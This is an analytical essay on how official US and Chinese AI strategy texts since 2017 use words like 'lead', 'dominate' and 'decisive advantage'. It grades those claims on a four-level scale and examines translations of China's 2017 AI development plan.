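# Dominance language in official US and Chinese AI strategy documents since 2017

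## The documents and the authority each one carries

Since 2017, the Chinese and US governments have stated in official documents that they mean to lead, win or dominate in artificial intelligence (AI). China's leaders have done so in state plans and Communist Party speeches, and US presidents of both parties have done so in executive orders, memoranda and a published strategy. The two countries also compete in trade, diplomacy and military power. Does either government officially hold that a lead in AI would settle this wider rivalry, whatever the loser's other strengths, or does it treat AI as one advantage among many, which a rival can offset elsewhere or erode over time?

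How much authority dominance language carries depends partly on the kind of document it appears in. Agency heads must follow a presidential order but can reject a commission's recommendations. Most of the evidence comes from four texts: China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission, or NSCAI), President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (the 2024 memorandum) and the White House's "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan).

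### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council released the 2017 Plan, which it had completed on 8 July. The standard English text is DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the work of four China specialists.
- October 2018: the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI.
- February 2019: President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI, an order that Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* dates to that month.
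- January 2021: the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law as part of the annual defence act, as the House Science Committee (2026) recounted.
- March 2021: NSCAI's *Final Report* appeared.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signed the 2024 memorandum, in full the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
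- 14 January 2025: Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, six days before he left office.
- 23 January 2025: Trump, back in office for three days, signed Executive Order 14179, in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.
- April 2025: the Politburo held a second study session on AI.
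- 23 July 2025: the White House released the Action Plan, in three parts on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy and security, as Ford (2025) reported in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.
- August 2025: the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions on spreading AI through the economy.
- 24 November 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14363, in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on AI for scientific discovery.
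- 11 December 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- 5 June 2026: Trump signed a new national security memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).
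- 29 September 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced, and which gave AI a new official name.

### Plans, readouts and Party journals in China

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 Plan as a notice instructing provincial governments and its own ministries to carry it out. The notice has force within the bureaucracy, where ministries design funding programmes to match it, provinces write local versions, and officials answer for the results to the superiors who decide their promotion. Because it is not a statute, companies are not legally required to follow it.

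The State Council made the instruction easier to follow by setting numerical targets. In DigiChina's translation, the core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries were to reach 10 trillion. The plan also set targets for the level of Chinese technology, and the wording of those targets needs separate treatment. The thirteen-year horizon differs from American practice, where a change of president can interrupt a strategy. The State Council usually adjusts course by issuing new documents and seldom revokes old ones.

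Any single phrase in the 2017 Plan may be weak evidence of policy. When the plan came out, its translators described it in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) as a familiar type of aspirational document, full of vague and grand ambitions. Rogier Creemers, who wrote the first part of the analysis, contrasted it with the American Moon landing programme, which had a single clear goal, and compared it to a child's list for Santa. He argued that some of its phrases had no policy purpose and were there to placate offices whose consent the drafters needed. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster traced the drafting to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had reason to tie AI to nearly every science programme it ran. The plan accordingly called for a new AI promotion office inside that ministry.

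None of the translators concluded that the plan was empty. Creemers noted that drafting it had used up real political capital and that considerable resources would follow, and Elsa Kania said its detailed research agenda and funding set it apart from rhetoric. Their analysis suggests, as a working rule, that a phrase in a Chinese plan is good evidence of policy when it comes with a target, a responsible ministry and money, and much weaker evidence when it stands alone in a preamble.

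Party texts have no legal form, yet they can carry more authority than the cabinet's documents. The Politburo, made up of about two dozen of the Party's most senior leaders, periodically holds a "collective study session", at which an expert lectures and General Secretary Xi Jinping then speaks. The state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary, known abroad as the readout. A readout contains few tasks or deadlines, but officials study it because it records Xi's own line, and they repeat its set phrases in later plans. A phrase stays current until Xi uses a different one. Outsiders see only the summary, though a fuller version of a speech sometimes appears later in *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee.

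*Qiushi* and other Party journals also print essays by officials and scholars. An article's authority depends more on who wrote it than on which journal printed it. A speech by Xi in *Qiushi* is an authoritative statement of policy. An essay by a professor in the same issue shows that editors under Party control found the argument acceptable, and perhaps useful, but no ministry has to act on it.

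### Recommendations, orders and slogans in the United States

Congress created NSCAI in the defence act for fiscal year 2019 solely to make recommendations to the President and Congress. Congress and the executive branch nominated its fifteen members, who included technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. They reached consensus on the final text and drafted laws and executive orders for others to adopt. By the Commission's own account, Congress had already written a number of its earlier proposals into the defence act for fiscal year 2021, and the executive branch had taken up others. Those proposals then gained legal force from the act and the agencies. The rest of the report remains the agreed opinion of fifteen well-connected people. It is strong evidence of how part of the American establishment saw AI in 2021, but it does not show that the government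 had made that view its policy.

An executive order binds officials of the executive branch, within limits. Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) explains that it is a president's written instruction to those officials, and that each one has a number, cites the president's authority and appears in the Federal Register. A president cannot use one to rewrite a statute or to spend money that Congress has not granted. For example, the order of September 2026 requires agencies to use the new name for AI in their own papers, but the law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), noted that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. The legal definition of AI is in the 2021 Act, and only Congress can change it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, took the order's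 deference to existing law as an admission that its effect might be limited.

Executive orders are also easy to revoke. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. It had lasted less than fifteen months. Executive Order 14141 lasted about six months before Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025, according to the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. A statute is harder to undo because Congress must pass a new act to repeal it.

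A national security memorandum works much like an executive order, except that the president addresses it to named officials and may keep parts of it secret. Biden sent the 2024 memorandum to more than two dozen offices, from the Vice President to the Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and set deadlines for many of their tasks. For example, the president's chief economic policy adviser had 180 days to coordinate a study of the sources of the American AI industry's competitive advantage. Such a memorandum has the same limits as any presidential instruction. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that without a new budget law the executive branch could do little to pay for more AI infrastructure. It interprets the verb "coordinate" in the memorandum's passage on infrastructure as a tacit admission that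 much of the authority lay with Congress, the states and local governments.

The 2024 memorandum is no longer in force, because Section 3(f) of the White House's NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" it and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says NSPM-11 was signed on 5 June 2026, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, also treats the Biden text as replaced. Biden had written the memorandum to fulfil a requirement of Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked that order at once but left the memorandum in force for another sixteen months. The memorandum is now a source for what the Biden administration held and for what agencies had to do until June 2026. The source for current policy is NSPM-11, which Trump addressed to fifteen offices. The Secretary of Commerce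 is not among them, although Biden had made the Commerce Department the main point of contact for AI companies.

The Action Plan looks like the most forceful of the American texts but is the least binding. It runs to 28 pages, mostly "Recommended Policy Actions", many of which name a lead agency. One of them, as reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI policy texts, calls for the White House budget office to work with all federal agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised that the plan is not formally binding and does not require agencies to take specific actions. The plan's introduction states that its objective is to "articulate policy recommendations" (White House, 2025). AGORA nonetheless lists the plan as "enacted", which could lead readers to mistake it for law.

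Still, the Action Plan has stronger White House backing than the Commission's report had. The president ordered it, his science office drafted it, and he signed three executive orders on the day of its release. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, called the key proposals "just that — proposals" but said the three orders put some of them into effect. On the same day, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what the agencies did. The Action Plan is therefore a reliable guide to White House aims in July 2025, but the orders show what the White House required.

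Publicity material carries the least authority. The White House issues fact sheets to present new orders to the press. In June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) announced Executive Order 14409 and listed the president's earlier AI measures. The White House website's menu puts "Lead the World in AI" first among nine top priorities, ahead of "Grow the Economy" and "Strengthen National Security". Nobody signs a menu item, it binds no official, and web staff can change it quickly, but it does show which phrases an administration likes to repeat.

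### The limits of public documents

Some of the policy is secret. In the first section of the 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration disclosed that a classified annex covered further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, a subject closely related to any official judgement about the rivalry. NSPM-11 also requires a new classified annex within 90 days, by early September 2026. The Commission released more than 2,500 pages of material and streamed its plenary sessions, but it too withheld what was classified. Even if no public American text contains the claim that an AI lead would be decisive, officials may have made that claim in an annex.

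Governments also publish their reasons selectively. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the chip technology that China needs for advanced AI. According to CSIS, the written justification at the time focused on China's military and on weapons of mass destruction, and some allies found this too thin for such a sharp reversal of 25 years of trade policy. The CSIS analysts inferred that a larger reason, the strategic importance of the most advanced AI, had gone mostly unstated in public until the 2024 memorandum. Their inference is plausible, though they are outsiders, and if they are right, the fuller public explanation came two years after the policy.

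The same analysts listed federal agencies, American AI companies, allies and adversaries as the memorandum's likely audiences. A sentence about leadership can instruct agencies, reassure allies and warn adversaries at the same time, and its wording may reflect all of these audiences. Chinese drafters also write for a mix of ministries, provinces, companies and foreign governments.

Most foreign readers know the Chinese texts only in English. The translators of the 2017 Plan first called it the "Next Generation" plan and changed this to "New Generation" in 2018 to match their other work. That change matters little, but the choice of English terms for how far ahead China intends to be matters more, and for those terms the Chinese original is the authority on what the State Council wrote.

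## Competitive advantage, leadership, dominance and decisive advantage

US and Chinese officials rarely define words such as "lead", "win" and "dominate", and the same word can express a modest claim in one text and an enormous one in another. Comparing the texts therefore requires a fixed scale. The following scale has four grades, each leaving rivals less room than the grade below it.

### Four grades of claim

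A competitive advantage means being better placed than a rival in one field. Other strengths can offset this advantage, and it can erode over time. For example, a country with cheap electricity has a competitive advantage in running data centres. A rival can offset it with more efficient chips or reduce it by building power stations. The country with cheap electricity may still be well behind in AI overall.

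AI leadership means being ahead of others in AI by some stated measure, such as the test scores of the best models, the number of trained researchers or the share of firms that use AI. A country can lead on one of these while trailing on another. An official who claims leadership is saying that the country ranks first, which goes further than saying it has a strength. The claim does not imply that rivals have been shut out, and the country in second place can still build its own systems, sell them and overtake the leader.

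AI dominance is a lead so large or so entrenched that others must work on the leader's terms. It differs from leadership in that others depend on the leader. If foreign companies cannot train a model without the leader's chips, they have to accept whatever conditions the leader attaches to the sale. A country whose models are far better than anyone else's is not dominant if others can manage without them.

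A decisive advantage is a lead that would let its holder prevail over rivals whatever their other strengths. A country that depends on a dominant power's technology can still use its army, allies and raw materials to resist, bargain or delay, but these would not be enough against a rival with a decisive advantage. The advantage is permanent if the losers can never recover.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) used a similar distinction in *The Manhattan Trap*. They described the prevailing view in US politics as a wish to preserve a general technological advantage over China, as distinct from a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in most fields. In their analysis, the case for such a race, unlike the wish for a general advantage, depends on the assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.

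### Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage"

The idea of decisive strategic advantage came from philosophers and AI theorists. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, until it left people far behind. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described a possible political consequence in *What is a Singleton?* (2005): a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. He thought such an order might arise if someone gained a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

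Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the first full statement of the idea. It defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The definition concerns what the holder could do, and Bostrom treated whether the holder would go on to found a single world authority as a separate question. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the strength of the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same entry suggests that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A state that could ruin its rival only by ruining itself would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

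In Bostrom's account, the outcome depends on the gap between the first project and the second. Katja Grace (2014), summarising his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, wrote that the gap widens if AI improves very quickly and if followers find it hard to copy the leader. Leaders in the earlier technology races he examined were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If progress keeps accelerating, a follower that started only slightly later might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a reply to the same post that new technologies normally spread, so anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI has to explain why AI is unusual. Whether any such explanation is sound is a separate dispute, but when an official text expresses the strong view, its writer should have an explanation to offer.

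Bostrom's standard is stricter than necessary for judging governments. If a government believes that AI would settle its rivalry with one other power, that belief amounts to a claim of decisive advantage, even if the government does not expect to control the whole world.

According to pimpale, people across the technology industry and government read Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024), which predicted that the United States and China would race for exclusive control of human-level AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this school of thought the "dominance doctrine". The name is confusing because the doctrine's followers expect other countries not only to depend on the leader, but also to be so far behind that the leader could easily disarm its opponents.

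### "Decisive" in military writing

Soldiers used the word "decisive" long before Bostrom, often for much smaller advantages than the one he describes. *JP 3-0*, the central US manual on operations that combine several armed services, describes a commander who "seeks decisive advantage" to seize the initiative and deny the enemy its objectives. The manual also has a "dominate" phase of sustained combat, followed by stabilisation and then the handover to a civil authority. Neither term implies that the enemy state could never fight again.

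The American services did not share a definition of "decisive." Charles Lawhorn, a major in the Army National Guard, surveyed their manuals for *Defining Decisive* (2001) and found no entry for the word in the Defense Department's dictionary. Only the Marine Corps had defined it, though the Army, Navy and Air Force also used it. Joint Vision 2020, a planning paper by the country's most senior military officer, called for forces that would be "decisive in war" but did not define the term either. Lawhorn also cited Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who warned that a defeated state may regard even the result of a whole war as temporary and look to politics to reverse it.

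American defence officials write in this tradition. When they promise a "decisive" edge from AI, they may mean only that it will help to win battles, so the adjective alone is weak evidence that they are making the strong claim.

### Four tests for an official sentence

Four questions help distinguish the strong claim from the weaker ones. Three follow the steps in the doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, in which a lead reinforces itself, turns into military power and finally allows the leader to neutralise its opponents permanently. The fourth, about an end point, comes from the idea of a race.

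One test for a sentence in these documents is whether it names an end point after which the contest is over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and that "there is no GDP race". Countries compete over national income every year without ever finishing. They accept a decisive strategic advantage as a finish line for AI and find it unclear what else could be one. A deadline does not pass this test, because a government that meets its goal of being first by 2030 can lose its place in 2031.

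A lead is self-reinforcing if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. In the strong version of this idea, AI systems take over AI research, so the country with the best systems also improves them fastest. There are milder versions in business. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) mentions the argument that customers will stay with an established platform because moving their AI models elsewhere is expensive. Such costs preserve a lead without necessarily widening it. The article disputes the assumption behind such arguments that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent position. An official who merely wants the national lead to "endure" has not claimed that it is self-reinforcing, since it might endure only because the government keeps paying for it.

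A lead in AI gives a decisive advantage only if it converts into enough power in other fields to overcome all the rival's other strengths. Almost every official who writes about AI expects it to help the economy and the armed forces, so that expectation alone establishes little. Between nuclear powers, the condition is very hard to meet. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, and that the gain would have to be sudden, because gradual gains would give other states time to keep roughly level.

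A decisive advantage is one from which rivals could never recover, so a warning that catching up would be slow or expensive does not describe one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI provides no decisive advantage, the losers of a race would not be dominated and may eventually catch up, which removes much of the reason to fear losing.

A decisive advantage requires overriding conversion, because without it the rival can fall back on its other strengths. An end point supports the case for a decisive advantage if reaching it would settle the wider rivalry and not just a technical competition. Feedback could produce either dominance or a decisive advantage, so it cannot separate the two. If the rival could never recover, the decisive advantage is permanent. The tests are of little help in telling a competitive advantage from leadership, which involves a claimed rank, or leadership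 from dominance, which involves the dependence of others.

If a sentence doesn't mention recovery, its drafters have neither claimed nor denied that recovery is impossible. The surrounding text may address the question.

### The bomb, the Moon and the dollar

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Despite this monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Some American hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war while the Soviet Union had no practical way to strike back, a period that pimpale says lasted until the mid-1950s. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled at the projected number of deaths.

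Readers of Katja Grace's post disagreed about whether the nuclear monopoly was a decisive advantage that the Americans chose not to use. One thought that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its small stock of bombs and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) also concludes that the American lead was too small to confer a dominant position. The second reader has the stronger case for the first years, when bombs were few and aircraft had to carry each one through Soviet air defences.

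Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bostrom asked only whether the holder could dominate, whereas pimpale also requires a plausible political will to do so, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. By that standard, the American nuclear monopoly was not decisive even if the bombers could have reached their targets. It fails the recovery test on any definition, because the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The American lead was not self-reinforcing either, because owning bombs did not slow Soviet physicists.

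Unlike the atomic monopoly, the race to the Moon had a clear end point. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, and the United States clearly won when its astronauts landed in July 1969. The victory brought prestige and some useful engineering, but it gave the United States no lasting power over the Soviet Union, which kept its nuclear arsenal and launched the first space station in 1971. After NASA retired its shuttles in 2011, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian spacecraft until 2020. The White House itself compared the AI race to the space race in the Action Plan, and the history shows that an official can speak literally of winning a race without claiming that the winner would control anything afterwards.

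The US dollar shows almost the reverse pattern. Banks and companies around the world have to work on American terms, although there has been no currency race with a winner or an end date. They use dollars because their trading partners do, which draws in still more users. The dollar's position also gives the US power in other areas. In 2014, for example, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients under US sanctions, although many of those clients' dealings were lawful in Europe. This is dominance but not a decisive advantage, because sanctioned governments can still fight, trade in other currencies and find partners, as Russia has done since 2022. It may not be permanent either. The dollar's share of the world's official currency reserves has fallen from around 70 per cent at the start of the century to below 60 per cent, and sterling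 held a similar position before the First World War but later lost it.

### Three invented sentences

Suppose a ministry announces, "By 2032 our country will rank first in the world in artificial intelligence and will use it to modernise every industry." This is a claim of leadership. The ministry has set 2032 as its own deadline, and other countries can keep competing after that. Modernising industry is a form of conversion, but rivals can do it too. The claim would be easier to check if the ministry had said how it would measure rank.

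A president's speechwriter might write, "We will win the AI race and secure a decisive edge for our forces by putting our chips in every data centre on earth." This sentence belongs under dominance because its main claim is about chips, and data centres that run on one country's hardware depend on that country for supplies. The words "win" and "decisive" suggest the highest grade, but the speechwriter doesn't say what would end the race, and the edge could be an ordinary military one that helps in a campaign. Nothing in the sentence rules out a rival's recovery.

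A third text might read: "The first nation to build self-improving machines will pass beyond the reach of any rival's army or economy, and no one will ever close the gap." In this account, the contest ends once the machines start to work, because they keep improving themselves and rivals cannot offset the growing lead with military or economic power. This is a claim of permanent decisive advantage, although it does not use the word "decisive". Without the last clause, it would still be a claim of decisive advantage, but it would leave open the possibility that a rival could later recover.

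## "World-leading" and "commanding heights" in China's 2017 plan

The State Council's 2017 Plan set out three steps. By 2020, Chinese AI technology and applications were to keep pace with advanced levels worldwide. By 2025, researchers were to make major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some technologies and applications were to reach a "world-leading level". By 2030, theory, technology and applications were to reach that level on the whole, and China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", in DigiChina's translation. Each step had its own output targets for industry. The plan also set goals for laws and ethical rules, including a capacity to assess and control the safety of AI by 2025.

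According to the 2017 plan, China ranked second in the world in research papers and invention patents, and its speech and image recognition were already world-leading. But the plan also stated that Chinese AI as a whole still trailed that of the developed countries. China lacked major original results, and the gaps were fairly large in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment, materials, components and software. Its laboratories and companies had not yet built an AI ecosystem with international influence, and it had far fewer top researchers than it needed. The day after the plan's release, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that companies such as Google and Amazon were welcome to open research centres in China and help train senior specialists (China Daily, 2017).

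### Three English versions of the goals

The official Chinese text is the State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017). Among the English versions, DigiChina's has probably had the most influence in Washington, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished it in *In Their Own Words*. Flora Sapio and two colleagues made another full translation, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). China Justice Observer, a legal information site, summarizes the three steps in one sentence for free in *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017) and sells the full text. The three English versions differ at several points that affect how ambitious the Plan seems.

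| Chinese text, with literal sense | DigiChina | Foundation for Law and International Affairs | China Justice Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: 差距较大, "gaps fairly large" | no equivalent | "huge gaps" | no equivalent |
| 2020: 与世界先进水平同步, "in step with world advanced level" | "in step with globally advanced levels" | "keep up" with "the advanced level of the world" | "keep pace with the world's advanced level" |
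| 2020: 国际第一方阵, "international first formation" | "the first echelon internationally" | "the international first phalanx" | no equivalent |
| 2025: 部分…达到世界领先水平, "some reach world-leading level" | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | "parts of the technology and application" at "a world-leading level" | no equivalent |
| 2030: 总体达到世界领先水平, "on the whole reach world-leading level" | "should achieve world-leading levels" | "achieve the world's leading level" | "will generally be world-leading" |
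| 2030: 世界主要人工智能创新中心, "world main AI innovation centre" | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" | no equivalent |
| 2030: 产业竞争力达到国际领先水平, "industrial competitiveness reaches internationally leading level" | "the world-leading level" | "the international advanced level" | no equivalent |

The plan's admission of weakness is too soft in DigiChina's translation and too harsh in the one by Sapio and her colleagues. DigiChina's translators merged two clauses, so their version has China lacking major original results in chips and algorithms but omits how large the gaps are. Sapio and her colleagues translated "fairly large" as "huge".

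### "World-leading level" and the missing "on the whole"

世界领先水平 (*shijie lingxian shuiping*) belongs to a scale of grades that Chinese officials and scientists use routinely. Panels that appraise research projects have long graded them as domestically advanced, domestically leading, internationally advanced or internationally leading. Many projects earn the top grade every year, because it means they are among the best of their kind, not necessarily the single best. The 2017 Plan's targets rise from "advanced" (先进, *xianjin*) in 2020 to "leading" (领先, *lingxian*) in some fields in 2025 and in most by 2030. By writing "advanced" for the industry's competitiveness in 2030, Sapio and her colleagues lowered that target by one grade.

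Several countries can be at a "world-leading" level at once. The 2017 plan already described Chinese speech and image recognition as world-leading, at a time when Google and Microsoft were also leaders in both fields.

The same grades appear in a 2016 plan that CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* describes as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. The Chinese text, *"互联网+"人工智能三年行动实施方案*, sets a goal for the country's overall AI technology and industry to be in step with the international level by 2018, with a lead in parts of the field and several globally leading companies. The State Council's 2017 plan in effect made this goal slightly more demanding and moved the deadline to 2020.

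The official Chinese text of the 2030 goal includes the qualifier 总体 (*zongti*, "overall" or "on the whole"). Both full translations render the word as "overall" in the 2020 goal but omit it from the 2030 goal. Only China Justice Observer's summary includes it there, as "generally". The omission makes the 2030 goal look total and hides the contrast with the 2025 goal, which called for only "some" (部分, *bufen*) technologies to be world-leading. With the qualifier, Chinese officials could reasonably report success in 2030 even if China were still buying its best chips abroad, provided that most of the field had become world-leading.

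The 2020 goal for industry similarly allows China to share its position with other countries. The plan uses the term 第一方阵 (*diyi fangzhen*), literally the first square of troops in a parade. DigiChina's translation, "first echelon", conveys the meaning fairly well, though it corresponds more exactly to 第一梯队 (*diyi tidui*), a more common phrase that the plan does not use here. Chinese writers apply both phrases to companies, universities and football teams in the leading group, and a country can join such a group without being at its head.

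### "The primary" or "a major" centre

Chinese has no articles and rarely marks plurals, so a translator of 主要创新中心 (*zhuyao chuangxin zhongxin*, "main innovation centre") has to decide whether it means the world's only such centre or one of several. Official outlets described the goal differently in July 2017. *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (State Council, 2017), on the government's own English website, gave it as "a global innovation center". The state-run China Daily had "an innovation center" (Zhang, 2017, *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence*), but the state broadcaster CGTN called it "the world's premier" one (Wang, 2017, *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*). Officials who wanted to reassure foreigners had a reason to prefer the milder wording, so the government's English is useful but not conclusive evidence.

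The Plan itself contains better evidence, but it supports both readings. Its passage on international competition uses the phrase 世界主要发达国家, which both full translations render as "the world's major developed countries". The first four characters are the same as in the 2030 goal, and here they plainly describe several countries. But AI was also to become the 主要动力 (*zhuyao dongli*) of industrial upgrading by 2025, and DigiChina's translators reasonably rendered this phrase as "the main driving force", in the singular.

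The Chinese wording establishes no more than "a major world centre for AI innovation", although it is compatible with a hope of being first. The phrase includes neither 之一 (*zhiyi*, "one of"), which would have made it clear that China expected equals, nor 首要 (*shouyao*, "foremost"), which would have put it alone at the top. DigiChina's translation, "the primary", reflects the stronger reading.

A similar phrase appears in the national innovation strategy of 2016, which set the goal of making China a 世界主要科学中心, a main world centre of science, by 2050. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quoted Wang Zhigang, another vice-minister of science and technology, who described the AI plan as a major step in carrying out that strategy. The AI plan therefore applied a stock phrase to one technology and set the date twenty years earlier, which is ambitious even on the milder translation.

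Some foreign summaries stated the goal much more strongly than any defensible translation would. Global Trade Alert (2017), a database of trade measures, recorded it as being the "unquestioned world leader" by 2030, but no phrase in the Chinese text corresponds to "unquestioned".

### First-mover advantage and the initiative

In the Plan's opening paragraph, the State Council listed building a 先发优势 (*xianfa youshi*) as one of its purposes. The term literally means "advantage of setting out first" and is accurately translated as "first-mover advantage". Chinese economic writing contrasts it with 后发优势 (*houfa youshi*), the latecomer's advantage of copying technology that others have paid to invent. The latecomer's advantage had helped China grow for decades, but the five-year plan of 2016 called for growth that relied more on first-mover advantage. The 2017 Plan therefore applied a general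 economic policy to AI. The phrase implies that acting early brings a benefit, but doesn't specify how large the benefit is or how long it lasts.

战略主动 (*zhanlüe zhudong*), or "strategic initiative", comes from military writing. In his 1938 lectures on the war against Japan, Mao Zedong defined the initiative as an army's freedom of action, as opposed to having the enemy force its moves. Chinese officials now use the word when discussing trade, diplomacy and technology. A country can hold the initiative, meaning it can choose its own course, without being able to dictate anyone else's.

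The Plan uses a much stronger word for what other countries want, saying that the major developed countries are trying to grasp 主导权 (*zhudaoquan*) in the new round of international competition in science and technology. The term means the power to direct events, and is the closest the Plan comes to "dominance". The next sentence calls on China to secure 主动, the initiative, and to create new competitive advantages. The English versions obscure this difference by translating 主导权 as "initiative" too. DigiChina's translation has the developed countries trying to "seize the initiative", and the translation by Sapio and her colleagues has them trying to "grasp the initiative". The Chinese text attributes the pursuit of control only to China's rivals, which may be tactful drafting, since few governments announce that they want control over others.

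### "Commanding heights" and Lenin

制高点 (*zhigaodian*) is literally a "controlling high point", a hill from which troops can fire on the ground below. The Plan uses the term twice. By 2030 China is to "occupy" the high point of AI science and technology. A later passage on the Plan's overall approach aims for China to be at the front in theory, hold the high point in technology, and have secure and controllable applications. Both full translations use "commanding heights" each time.

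That English phrase already had a political meaning. In 1922 Lenin used it to defend his New Economic Policy, under which the Soviet government tolerated private trade but kept industries such as steel and the railways. Levy (1999), reviewing Daniel Yergin and Joseph Stanislaw's history *The Commanding Heights*, described the phrase as an old military metaphor by which Lenin meant state control of the most important elements of the economy. English-speaking economists have since used it for the key industries that a government owns or controls.

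For an English reader, this echo adds two ideas that are absent from the Chinese sentence. The first is state ownership. The Chinese government does control banking, telecommunications and much heavy industry, but officials usually call these the 命脉 (*mingmai*, "lifelines") of the economy. The Plan lists a "market-dominant" approach among its basic principles and leaves companies to choose their own technical routes. The second is exclusive possession. Lenin's heights belonged only to the Soviet state, which ruled everyone else. The high point in the Plan is a position in a contest among countries, and the Plan does not explain what its holder could make the others do.

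Some of the phrase's force comes from the Chinese rather than the echo. The first character, 制, means to control or subdue, so "commanding" is a faithful translation. The drafters' usage suggests something looser than the dominance the image would literally imply. At a January 2026 Politburo session on future industries (CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, 2026), Xi used the same term for the high points of science, technology and industry in general, together with the initiative in development. Because the term fits any promising industry, it carries little information about AI.

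An article by a Chinese writer on the technology trade site Laoyaoba does say what the high ground would bring. It calls AI the strategic high point of competition between great powers and says that whoever gets there first will have "more say" (更多话语权) on the international stage. The article lacks the authority of a State Council notice, but it uses the term at its most dramatic while promising only a fairly modest benefit.

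### Xi Jinping at the 2018 study session

On 31 October 2018, the Politburo held its first study session on AI. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on the Plan, gave the lecture, and Xi then spoke. The fullest English version of the session's readout is DigiChina's *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018).

Xi described AI as a strategic technology with a "lead goose" (头雁, *touyan*) effect, referring to the bird at the front of a flying formation. He meant that AI affects an economy broadly, pulling other technologies and industries along behind it. Foreigners could easily take the goose to be China.

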